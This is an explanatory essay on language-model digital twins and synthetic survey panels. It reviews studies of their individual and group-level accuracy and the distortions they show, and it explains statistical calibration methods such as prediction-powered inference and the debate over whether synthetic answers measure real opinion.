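The best-known digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their life story and their views on society. The same people then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

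Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again, and many of their answers had changed. Park and colleagues therefore compared the twins' accuracy with people's own consistency. In their original 2024 results, the twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, meaning that they matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this is different from getting 85% of the answers right. Twins with only demographic information scored about 70%.

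A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and gives the unadjusted figures for 150 questions. The last column of the table shows those figures divided by people's own consistency, 79.5%.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
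| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 85% is only 10 points above the 75% scored by predicting the most common answer for everyone. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a twin closes. A twin built from the interview closes half of the gap, one built from the interview and survey answers together closes two-thirds, and one built from demographics alone closes very little.

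A digital twin can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. If a woman says yes to a question 90% of the time, depending on her mood, her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

Some of the twins' success comes from finding answers in the transcripts. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but participants had still mentioned in passing the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. For about four in ten, the interview gave the model some basis for inferring the answer.

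The twins did worse on the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographics. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions.

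### Digital twins as funhouse mirrors

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on a much wider range of tasks. They built each twin from a person's answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

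Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale's range, which gives an accuracy of 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

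| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Compared with demographics alone, the hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but did not clearly improve accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics alone might answer 3 for both. Twins built from the full information might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order.

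Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- **Insufficient individuation:** The twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping:** The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins with only demographic information.
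- **Representation bias:** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias:** The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology such as hiring algorithms.
- **Hyper-rationality:** The twins knew too much and reasoned too well, like the simulated participants who gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

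An exception to the last distortion involved the default effect, which is people's tendency to stay with whatever option they get if they do nothing. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included the classic result.

Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23, using GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

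A correlation of 0.20 is low, but that may be because the task is hard. Peng and colleagues gave the same personal information to a conventional machine-learning program and trained it on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with training data from 650 people. It needed data from about 180 people to match the twins, which were given nobody's answers to that question. Five hundred of a person's answers seem to reveal only a little about how that person will respond in a new study.

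Scimex announced the study's publication in *Science Advances* (*AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on*). Gupta's (2026) September article for Science News, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, very probably covers the same study, so it should not count as separate evidence against digital twins.

### Why the two sets of results look so different

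The results differ partly because the researchers calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, whereas the 2024 study by Park and colleagues compared one person's answers to different questions. The second method gives higher figures because some answers are high for almost everyone. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, twins that all have the average personality will reproduce that pattern without capturing how people differ.

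In the revised study, twins given only demographic data reached a correlation of 0.73 on the personality questionnaire. But their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the average for everyone.

The twins were also tested on different tasks. Park and colleagues' twins did best on questions about attitudes and circumstances, which people often discuss in a long interview about their lives. Peng and colleagues tested theirs on many new experiments, whose outcomes are less obviously related to anything the person had said.

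Park and colleagues checked for several of the funhouse distortions and found that rich information reduced most of them. Twins given interviews and survey answers matched their own person's answers on 73% of questions and a generic simulation's on 64%. Twins given only demographics matched their person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%. Newer models may have helped too. GPT-4o, an older model, benefited less from rich information on some measures, but neither study separates the effect of newer models from that of easier questions.

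Rich information also reduced the excessive consistency described in the previous section. The average correlation between two survey questions was 0.36 for twins with only demographics, 0.21 for twins with interviews and survey answers, and 0.12 for people. But the added information did not make the twins' choices in the economic games less rational.

### Matching each person or matching the whole group

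Suppose 100 people have the same profile, and 60 of them would answer yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 60 people but estimates support at 100%. A model that predicts yes at random 60% of the time estimates support at about 60%, but is right about 52 people on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). Without more information about these people, improving the individual predictions makes the estimate of group support worse, and vice versa.

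The same conflict affects answers on a numerical scale. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, *s* that of the twins' answers, and *r* the correlation between them. If the averages match,

mean squared error = σ² + *s*² − 2*r*σ*s*

The mean squared error is smallest when *s* = *r*σ. With a correlation of 0.2, the twins should vary only one-fifth as much as people do. If they varied as much as people, their mean squared error would be 1.6σ², which is worse than the σ² from predicting the average for everyone. A good forecaster of individuals should therefore show some variance compression, even though it is a fault in a synthetic sample.

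To predict participants' choices in economic games, Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and choices. The model's average error was 0.24, lower than that of any twin that relied on a prompt alone, but it predicted almost the same choice for everyone.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, published in November, Huang and Lee (2026) looked for the conflict while changing only the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted how 340 people had answered two questions about vaccines. Each prompt gave six facts about a person. The researchers changed where the person's party appeared and whether the prompt was casual or resembled a formal survey record.

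They measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, a score that corrects for chance and penalises large misses more than small ones. Agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven increases remained clear after they corrected for the number of tests. The effect on the overall distribution depended on the model. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts improved Claude's individual agreement but made its overall distribution less accurate. The other two models did not show this conflict.

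Claude's improvement in weighted kappa is less impressive than it sounds, because the score can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they get no closer to people's answers. Claude's squared errors increased slightly under the formal prompts, averaged over the different positions of party. Researchers who want better individual predictions should therefore check the size of the errors as well as weighted kappa.

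Asking a model for probabilities instead of single answers avoids much of the conflict between predicting individuals and predicting the group average. In the example of 100 people, a model could give each person a 60% chance of saying yes. The average of these probabilities is the correct level of support, and "yes" is the best guess for each person. The probabilities still have to be accurate.

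### Forecasting the results of experiments

In an experiment, researchers usually want to know the treatment effect, the difference between the average answer of people who received a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and the average answer of people who did not. To predict it, they have a model answer for many personas in each group and subtract one average from the other.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly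 different set of 476 effects.

Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 did well because its training data included the results. They looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online before the training data ended, and the correlations remained high. GPT-4 was therefore not simply repeating results, though it may still have learned from earlier experiments on similar subjects, as a human expert would.

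The predicted effects were too large, about twice the actual size according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote about the study for The Conversation. As with the difficulty of exam questions, a strong correlation does not rule out this kind of error.

Like GPT-3.5's exaggerated partisan ratings, such predictions would lead researchers to recruit too few people. If the predicted effect is twice the real one, a study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect will have only about a 29% chance.

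The right correction for exaggerated effects varies, so researchers can't rely on halving every prediction. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted effects that were typically 8.2 times too large when given only demographics and 4.9 times too large when given interviews and survey answers. One cause is variance compression, which means that synthetic answers vary less than human ones. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation of synthetic answers is 70% of the human one, a correct difference between averages looks 43% too large.

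Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may have been lower because ranking many treatments with the same aim is harder than telling a strong treatment in one experiment from a weak one in another. The charity with two letters faces the harder task. It might do best to combine forecasts from people and a model, which Bickley reports was more accurate than using either alone.

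### When people show no effect

Predicting the size of an effect is different from predicting whether it exists. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Each model reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, such as a message making people more generous.

The models reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a message might persuade young people more than old people. Researchers often need to know about interactions to decide whom to target. The models also did worse on socially sensitive subjects, such as race, gender and ethics.

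The most troubling result is that the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people had shown none, about as often as they reproduced a main effect that people had shown. Suppose a researcher thinks a new hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. If a model produces a significant effect 77% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 75% when it is false, a significant result raises that chance only to about 51%.

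Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the extra effects might be real ones that the human studies missed, because synthetic answers contain less noise. That may explain some cases, but not all. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, people showed almost no effect (0.04 standard deviations). Twins given only demographics showed a significant positive effect of 0.23, while twins given survey answers showed a significant negative effect of 0.16. These two effects have opposite signs, so at least one must be false.

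This is compatible with the strong correlations that Ashokkumar and colleagues found. A model can predict larger effects where people show larger ones and still produce a small false effect where people show none. With enough synthetic answers, that false effect will become statistically significant.

### Centaur and other models trained on human choices

Fine-tuning on human data might correct some of these errors. The best-known attempt is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on over 10 million choices people made in psychology experiments. In a 2025 *Nature* article, they present it as a model that can predict and capture human cognition.

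Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the Llama model underneath may be too weak, or that their questions and format differed too much from Centaur's training data. Their test shows that training on millions of choices doesn't guarantee good predictions in other kinds of study, but it doesn't show that Centaur predicts badly in the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

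In *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin warns against treating agreement between models' and people's answers as an explanation of how people think. A calculator and a child may both answer 56 to 7 × 8, but the calculator's answer doesn't reveal how the child worked it out. Lin's argument covers language models in general, including those claimed to capture cognition. It matters less to someone who only needs a forecast, although a model that reaches the right answer differently from people may fail when the task changes.

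Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. After fine-tuning on these responses, their best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, matched the distribution of people's answers in unseen studies 36% more closely.

Training seems to help individual predictions most when the model has detailed information about each person. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on Park and colleagues' survey questions from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model had each person's interviews and survey answers. A version trained with only demographics reached 62.2%. However, both versions had learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

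### Why good averages can come with poor twins

Suppose the charity asks people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they are to donate. The average is 4.0 after the first letter and 4.5 after the second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. A model predicts 5.0 for everyone who read the first letter and 5.5 for everyone who read the second. Both predicted averages are one point too high, and the model cannot distinguish between people who read the same letter. But it predicts the 0.5-point difference between the letters exactly, because the two errors cancel out.

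Across everyone in this experiment, the correlation between predicted and real answers is only 0.16, and all of it comes from knowing which letter each person read. People in some of the 19 studies also saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to those differences. This probably explains why GPT-4.1 reached a correlation of 0.08 in the funhouse study without any information about the participants.

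Averages are also easier to predict because they contain less noise. One person may give a low rating because she has just paid a large bill. Across hundreds of people in each group, such influences largely cancel out. A model's predictions can therefore have a correlation of 0.85 for average effects and 0.20 for individuals.

Park and colleagues tested predictions of both individual answers and average effects for the same people. Twins based on a short self-description matched only 59.7% of survey answers, about the same as predicting the most common answer for everyone. Yet across five experiments, their effect sizes had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the human ones, about as high as for twins based on interviews, which predicted individual answers much more accurately. Five experiments are too few for a precise comparison, but the result shows that a model can rank a set of effects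 correctly without predicting individuals well.

The reverse can happen too. A twin given a supporter's record of donating every December for ten years may predict her next donation very accurately. But if it predicts the same donation whichever letter she receives, it doesn't help in choosing between the letters.

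## How far can a small human sample correct synthetic answers?

A polling firm that doubts its synthetic panel can still use it by measuring the model's error with a human sample and subtracting that error from the synthetic results.

### Resemblance and calibration

Hullman and colleagues call this approach statistical calibration. They contrast it with heuristic validation, the more common practice of showing that a model's answers resemble human ones in some studies and assuming that the match carries over to others.

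One condition for this to work as a general method is that the model's training data contain none of the situations the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, the model's success in the test may come from memory. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their training data, so a researcher can be sure of this only by using a model with open training data or studies newer than the model.

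The other condition is that the model's errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Even small errors can do so. Suppose a model overstates every Democrat's donation to a charity by $2 and understates every Republican's by $2. If the parties are equally large, the average donation is right, but the gap between the parties is off by $4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression that used its labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

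Statistical calibration measures the model's errors, so they don't need to be small. It assumes that the people who answer come from the same population as the people whose answers the model predicts, and that the model was not trained on these people's answers. The training data can still include text about the question and earlier polls on it.

### The average prediction plus the average error

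The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. Suppose the firm asks 500 randomly chosen adults whether the snow shovel price rise is unfair, and takes the profiles of 100,000 other adults from census records. The model predicts an answer for each of the 100,000, and 60% of its predictions are "unfair". It also predicts answers for the 500 without seeing what they said, and 59% of those predictions are "unfair". Only 50% of the 500 call the price rise unfair, so the average human-minus-model error is −9 points. The firm adds this to the 60% and reports 51%.

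In symbols, *Yᵢ* is person *i*'s answer (1 for unfair, 0 otherwise), *f*(*Xᵢ*) is the model's prediction from that person's profile, and *X̃ⱼ* is the profile of someone the firm did not ask. With *n* people asked and *N* others,

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ⱼ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*))

A poor model does not bias the estimate. Let θ be the true share and *m* the average prediction the model would give for the whole population. Over many samples, the first term averages *m* and the second averages θ − *m*, so their sum averages θ, whatever *m* is. If the model's average error grew by 30 points, the average correction would also grow by 30 points. However, unbiased means right on average over many samples, and any single group of 500 can still be unrepresentative by chance.

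The method is much older than language models. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues also mention this connection.

Rearranging the formula shows what the model contributes:

estimate = average human answer + (average prediction for the *N* − average prediction for the *n*)

In the example, this is 50 + (60 − 59) = 51. The firm raises its human result by one point because the predictions suggest that the 500 people happened to be slightly less inclined to object than the population is.

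### Why a correct overall percentage earns nothing

If the two groups are separate random samples, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

The second term almost disappears when *N* is large. The first term depends on how much the model's errors differ from person to person, so an error that is the same for everyone does not increase it.

Suppose the population consists of two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other call the price rise unfair. Model A predicts a 50% chance for everyone, which matches the overall rate. But its average prediction is the same for any set of people, so the adjustment is always zero and the firm gains nothing. Model B predicts 95% and 35%, which is 15 points too high in both groups. The correction removes the 15 points, and because model B's predictions differ between the groups, the 500 answers become as informative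 as 781.

The firm can also decide how much weight to give the predictions by multiplying the adjustment by a number λ. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, *s* that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two across people. With unlimited predictions, the variance is

(σ² − 2λρσ*s* + λ²*s*²)/*n*

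This variance is smallest when λ = ρσ/*s*, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. An average of the human answers alone would have a variance of σ²/*n*, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from *n*/(1 − ρ²) people. Statisticians call that number the effective sample size. The table shows it for 500 people, with the 95% margin of error for a question on which people split evenly.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
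|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±4.4 |
| 0.2 | 521 | ±4.3 |
| 0.3 | 549 | ±4.2 |
| 0.5 | 667 | ±3.8 |
| 0.7 | 980 | ±3.1 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | ±1.9 |

The digital twins in the funhouse study had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts, which would be worth 21 extra people.

The weight matters a lot when the correlation is low. If the predictions vary as much as people's answers do and ρ is 0.3, full weight gives a variance of 1.4σ²/*n*. The firm's 500 people then give only as much precision as 357 would without the model, so the firm would do better to ignore the model. When predictions and answers vary equally, full weight helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

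The firm has to estimate the best weight from its human answers, which introduces another error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when the predictions are still worth using. For normally distributed answers and unlimited predictions, their correlation with the human answers must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.04 for 500 people but 0.24 for 20. Using the same answers to choose the weight and make the estimate tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half, and swapping the halves. Splitting the sample raises the required correlation to 0.06 for 500 people and 0.35 for 20.

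### What the predictions have saved so far

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply this method to experiments. Human participants provide the gold standard, and the researcher treats the model's predictions as extra observations that may be informative. Broska and colleagues also show how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%.

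Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on the prices of human answers and predictions. The gain is also smaller when the number of predictions is limited, because ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*) then replaces ρ² in the formula. Suppose 500 people answer at $5 each, a prediction costs one cent, and ρ is 0.3. Predictions for 5,000 others cost $50 and improve the estimate as much as surveying about 45 more people, which would cost about $225. Predictions for 50,000 others cost $500 and improve it as much as surveying about 49 more people, so the additional $450 adds the equivalent of only about four people.

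These prices come from van Loon and Kanopka (2026), *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a guide to their free software. Their own example looks much more favourable, but it uses simulated data. With a budget of $5,000, the software recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others, which together are as informative as about 1,900 people. The simulated predictions are the true answers plus random noise, and their correlations with the true answers are about 0.64 and 0.77 in the two experimental groups, far higher than models have achieved in most studies of real people.

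Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and correction in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate Americans' daily calorie intake and average answers to two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. For each estimate, they had 100 human answers to correct the model. The table shows the average error over the three questions, as a percentage of the true average, and the range of gains across the questions.

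| Source of the predictions | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Profile and persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

Most of the fall in error came from the 100 people's answers. The best weights on the predictions averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question. Even where the gain was 14%, using the same people's answers alone would have made the typical error only about 7% larger. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the predictions full weight, every method lost precision, equivalent to losing 14 to 73 of the 100 people.

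In a test of different ways to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction, the error was smallest when 200 went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Using all 1,000 for both would break the method's assumptions. A model usually makes smaller errors on answers it has already seen, so the correction would be too small for people whose answers it hasn't seen.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the amount of human data needed. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a method called Distribution Shift Alignment that cut it by 53% to 69%, a much larger reduction than any in the table. However, fine-tuning alone does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

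The largest recent test, Wei and Zhu's *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), covers 83 questions and combines two American surveys with census files of over three million people each. It compared language models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, with conventional machine-learning programs trained on earlier rounds of the surveys. The best language-model set-ups raised the effective sample size by 2.8% for opinions and 2.6% for health, while the conventional programs raised it by 7.5% and 12.2%. In the opinion survey, which had 3,544 people, the language models' gain was equivalent to about 99 extra interviews and the conventional programs' gain to about 266.

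The conventional programs had a large advantage because they learned from tens of thousands of earlier responses to the opinion survey and millions to the health survey. A conventional program needed about 1,000 earlier answers to match GPT-5-mini's correlation of 0.44 in predicting how people rate their own health. A new question has no earlier answers, so language models are most useful for correcting a survey when its questions are new.

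Better models might increase these gains, but people are hard to predict from the facts researchers usually have. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best entry explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship and less of the variation in the other five outcomes. With predictions that explained 23% of the variation, a sample of 500 people would give estimates about as precise as a sample of 650 without them.

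People's inconsistency also limits how much a model can help. Suppose people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.64. Even a model that perfectly predicted everyone's usual answer would correlate at only 0.8 with their answers on a given day, which would make a sample of 500 people worth at most 1,389 people. Current models are well below this limit, so inconsistency cannot be the main reason for their small gains.

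### A correction for everyone can be wrong for each group

A correction that fixes a firm's overall estimate can still leave its estimates for men and women wrong. Suppose the model is 6 points too high for women and 2 points too high for men. If the groups are equally large, the overall correction subtracts 4 points from both. The overall figure is then right, but women are still 2 points too high and men are 2 points too low, so the gap between them is off by 4 points, as before. As Mozer points out, a larger human sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the average error more precise. The same problem arises in an experiment if the model's error differs between the treatment and control groups.

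Krsteski and colleagues found that, in the calorie data, correcting a fine-tuned model's overall estimate reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell in the other five groups they examined, which were defined by race or income.

The solution is to correct each group with its own members' answers, but the predictions then add little precision for small groups. If the 500 people include 60 rural young men and ρ is 0.3 within that group, the predictions help about as much as interviewing six more of them. The margin of error falls from about 12.7 to 12.1 points. A campaign that wants to know what rural young men think still has to interview more of them.

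### Trust, correct or walk away

The human sample must also come from the population the firm wants to study. Suppose a model's estimates are 5 points too high for university students and 15 points too high for all adults. If a psychologist measures the error on students and uses it to correct the estimate for all adults, the corrected estimate will still be 10 points too high. A random sample can lead to a similar error if the people who reply differ from those who do not.

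Tigre and Souto proposed a scheme in September 2026 for deciding what to do with a synthetic consumer panel, one customer segment at a time. A company first checks whether the panel contains the right kinds of customer, whether its answers match those of similar real customers, and whether different models agree. Failing these checks can rule a panel out, but passing them is not enough to approve it. The scheme has three possible verdicts:

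- **Trust:** The company uses the synthetic answers as they are. This requires human answers to the target question that nobody used to build or tune the panel.
- **Correct:** The company adjusts the estimate for the model's errors and for who replied. In addition to human answers, this requires the invitation list and the assumptions about nonresponse set out in the first section.
- **Walk away:** The company does not use the synthetic estimate, because the panel has failed and the conditions for correcting it do not hold.

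The correction extends the idea behind prediction-powered inference. The model predicts an answer for everyone on the invitation list, and the company measures the model's errors on those who replied. If only one in ten people of a certain kind replied, the model's error for each of them counts ten times, to also represent the nine who didn't reply.

In simulations of this method, the bias stayed below 0.03 if either the estimated chances of replying or the predicted answers were correct, although in some cases the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time. When a person's chance of replying depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.23. The company cannot detect this dependence from its own data, because it would need the missing answers to do so.

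Tigre and Souto also ran their checks on two real datasets with paired human and synthetic answers. In the American National Election Studies, the synthetic answers failed the checks for some subgroups. In a collection of digital twins, they found no failure on pricing across the whole sample, but the twins did not meet the standard for trust in particular subgroups or on behavioural tasks. Neither dataset lists the people who were invited but did not reply, so they could not use the scheme to make a correction.

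The scheme's demands are reasonable, but they leave little room to save money by replacing people with a model, because the company must ask some people the question even to reach a verdict of "trust". Hullman and colleagues raise a related doubt about calibration in general, which is that a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably may not need the model.

### Can old errors correct a new question?

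Reusing the errors measured on earlier questions would spare a firm new interviews, but it can make an estimate worse. If the model was 6 points too high on last month's question and is 4 points too low on this month's, subtracting 6 points makes the estimate 10 points too low. The guarantee of prediction-powered inference does not cover this, because it depends on human answers to the question being estimated. Errors can differ even between questions on similar subjects. In Verasight's June test, GPT-5.4 was accurate on Trump's approval but not on deportation policy, although both are familiar partisan questions.

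Hullman and colleagues describe a more defensible approach, which Manning and Horton used in 2025 for economic games. The researcher first lists every version of the game the study is meant to cover, varying details such as the number of players. People then play a random selection of these versions. Because the selection is random, the model's average accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some versions.

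A polling firm with 100 questions could do the same by asking people a random 20 of them. The firm would then know roughly how large the model's errors are on the other 80, but not which questions have the large errors. That matters because, as Bang and colleagues found, a few questions can account for much of a model's total error.

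## Is predicting an answer the same as asking someone?

A hypothetical city plans to charge drivers for entering its centre. For a year, every poll of residents has put support at about 60%, and so has a synthetic panel. Last week, a trial of the payment system billed thousands of drivers ten times the correct amount, and support fell to 45%. A firm that interviews 1,000 residents this week will get a figure close to 45%. The synthetic panel will still give 60%, because its model finished training in the spring, before the billing error.

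The panel's error this week is an ordinary failed forecast. Some critics make the stronger claim that the panel was not measuring residents' support even in the year its figure was right.

### What makes an answer a measurement

A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. A printed table of average temperatures for each date gives nearly the same reading on a typical day, but a heatwave does not change the table. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues applied this distinction to psychological tests. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlation is not enough, since the table also correlates with the temperature.

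By this standard, a resident's answer measures her support for the charge if that support leads her to tick "support". The answer of a synthetic respondent modelled on her comes from a persona prompt and from text that other people wrote, so if she changes her mind, only her own answer will change.

People's opinions do have some influence on the model's answers. Dillion and colleagues show how in a diagram, in which human minds produce text, developers train a model on it, and the model produces answers when a researcher prompts it. But these are the past opinions of people who wrote something down, and the city wants to know what its residents think now.

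Test makers already look for evidence of how people arrive at their answers. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidelines, call this "evidence based on response processes." One way to collect it is the cognitive interview, where researchers ask people how they understood a question or how sure they are of their answer. D'Alessandro and Thompson, in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, say it is unclear whether models can simulate such interviews, because the interviews are meant to find out how people with different reading abilities, knowledge and attention cope with the wording. A model can give a plausible explanation of its answer, but the explanation doesn't show how any person would have arrived at that answer.

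An older account of validity is more favourable to models. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers validate a measure by checking whether it relates to other measures as theory predicts, as in the earlier example of work engagement and performance. Synthetic answers could pass these checks, though they have often failed so far. In a 2024 study that D'Alessandro and Thompson describe, people's judgments about purity and loyalty correlated positively, while GPT-3.5's correlated negatively. A better model might reproduce the positive correlation, so the objection in principle depends on accepting something like Borsboom's causal account.

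In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) use a thought experiment about an alien to make a similar argument. A researcher is using a seven-point scale to study which of two website designs people prefer. An alien appears, nudges the mouse and registers a 2. When a person chooses 2, the researcher takes it as a preference because she can imagine being in that person's place. She can't imagine being the alien, so she has no such grounds for treating its 2 as a preference. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that language models are less foreign than aliens because they learn from human text, but they still think researchers have little basis for imagining themselves in a model's place.

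### In defence of forecasts

Scientists often use stand-ins for what they want to study. Supporters of synthetic participants compare them to climate models, which are not the climate itself, according to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026). Biologists study vision in rats, which have a visual system but no communication code directly analogous to human language, as Trott notes in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*. Language researchers therefore have no comparable animal to study.

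Pollsters also publish figures that are partly inferred. When they give extra weight to respondents from groups that rarely reply, they use those respondents' answers to stand in for people who did not reply. Some pollsters use statistical models to estimate opinion in districts where they interviewed only a few people. Anyone who rejects synthetic respondents only because their answers are inferred would have to reject these methods too.

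*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) describes a philosophical disagreement about when to trust a simulation. Reliabilists hold that a good record of results can justify trust in a simulation even if nobody understands how it works. Their opponents reply that a flawed process can produce correct results, so researchers also need to examine the process.

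For many decisions, the reliabilists' standard is enough. Suppose the city council will introduce the charge if most residents support it. The synthetic panel estimates support at 75%, and its typical error on similar local questions has been 7 points. The council would make the wrong choice only if the panel were off by more than three times its typical error. If the estimate were 53%, the council would need to ask residents.

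Last week's billing error shows how this differs from what pollsters do. A pollster weights and models answers that residents gave this week, so the estimate falls if the error changed their minds. The synthetic panel's estimate falls only if someone adds the news to the prompt. If the firm does this and the estimate drops to 50%, it has a useful forecast sooner than a poll could provide one. But the panel would also have given 50% if the error hadn't changed residents' minds, because the prompt would have been the same.

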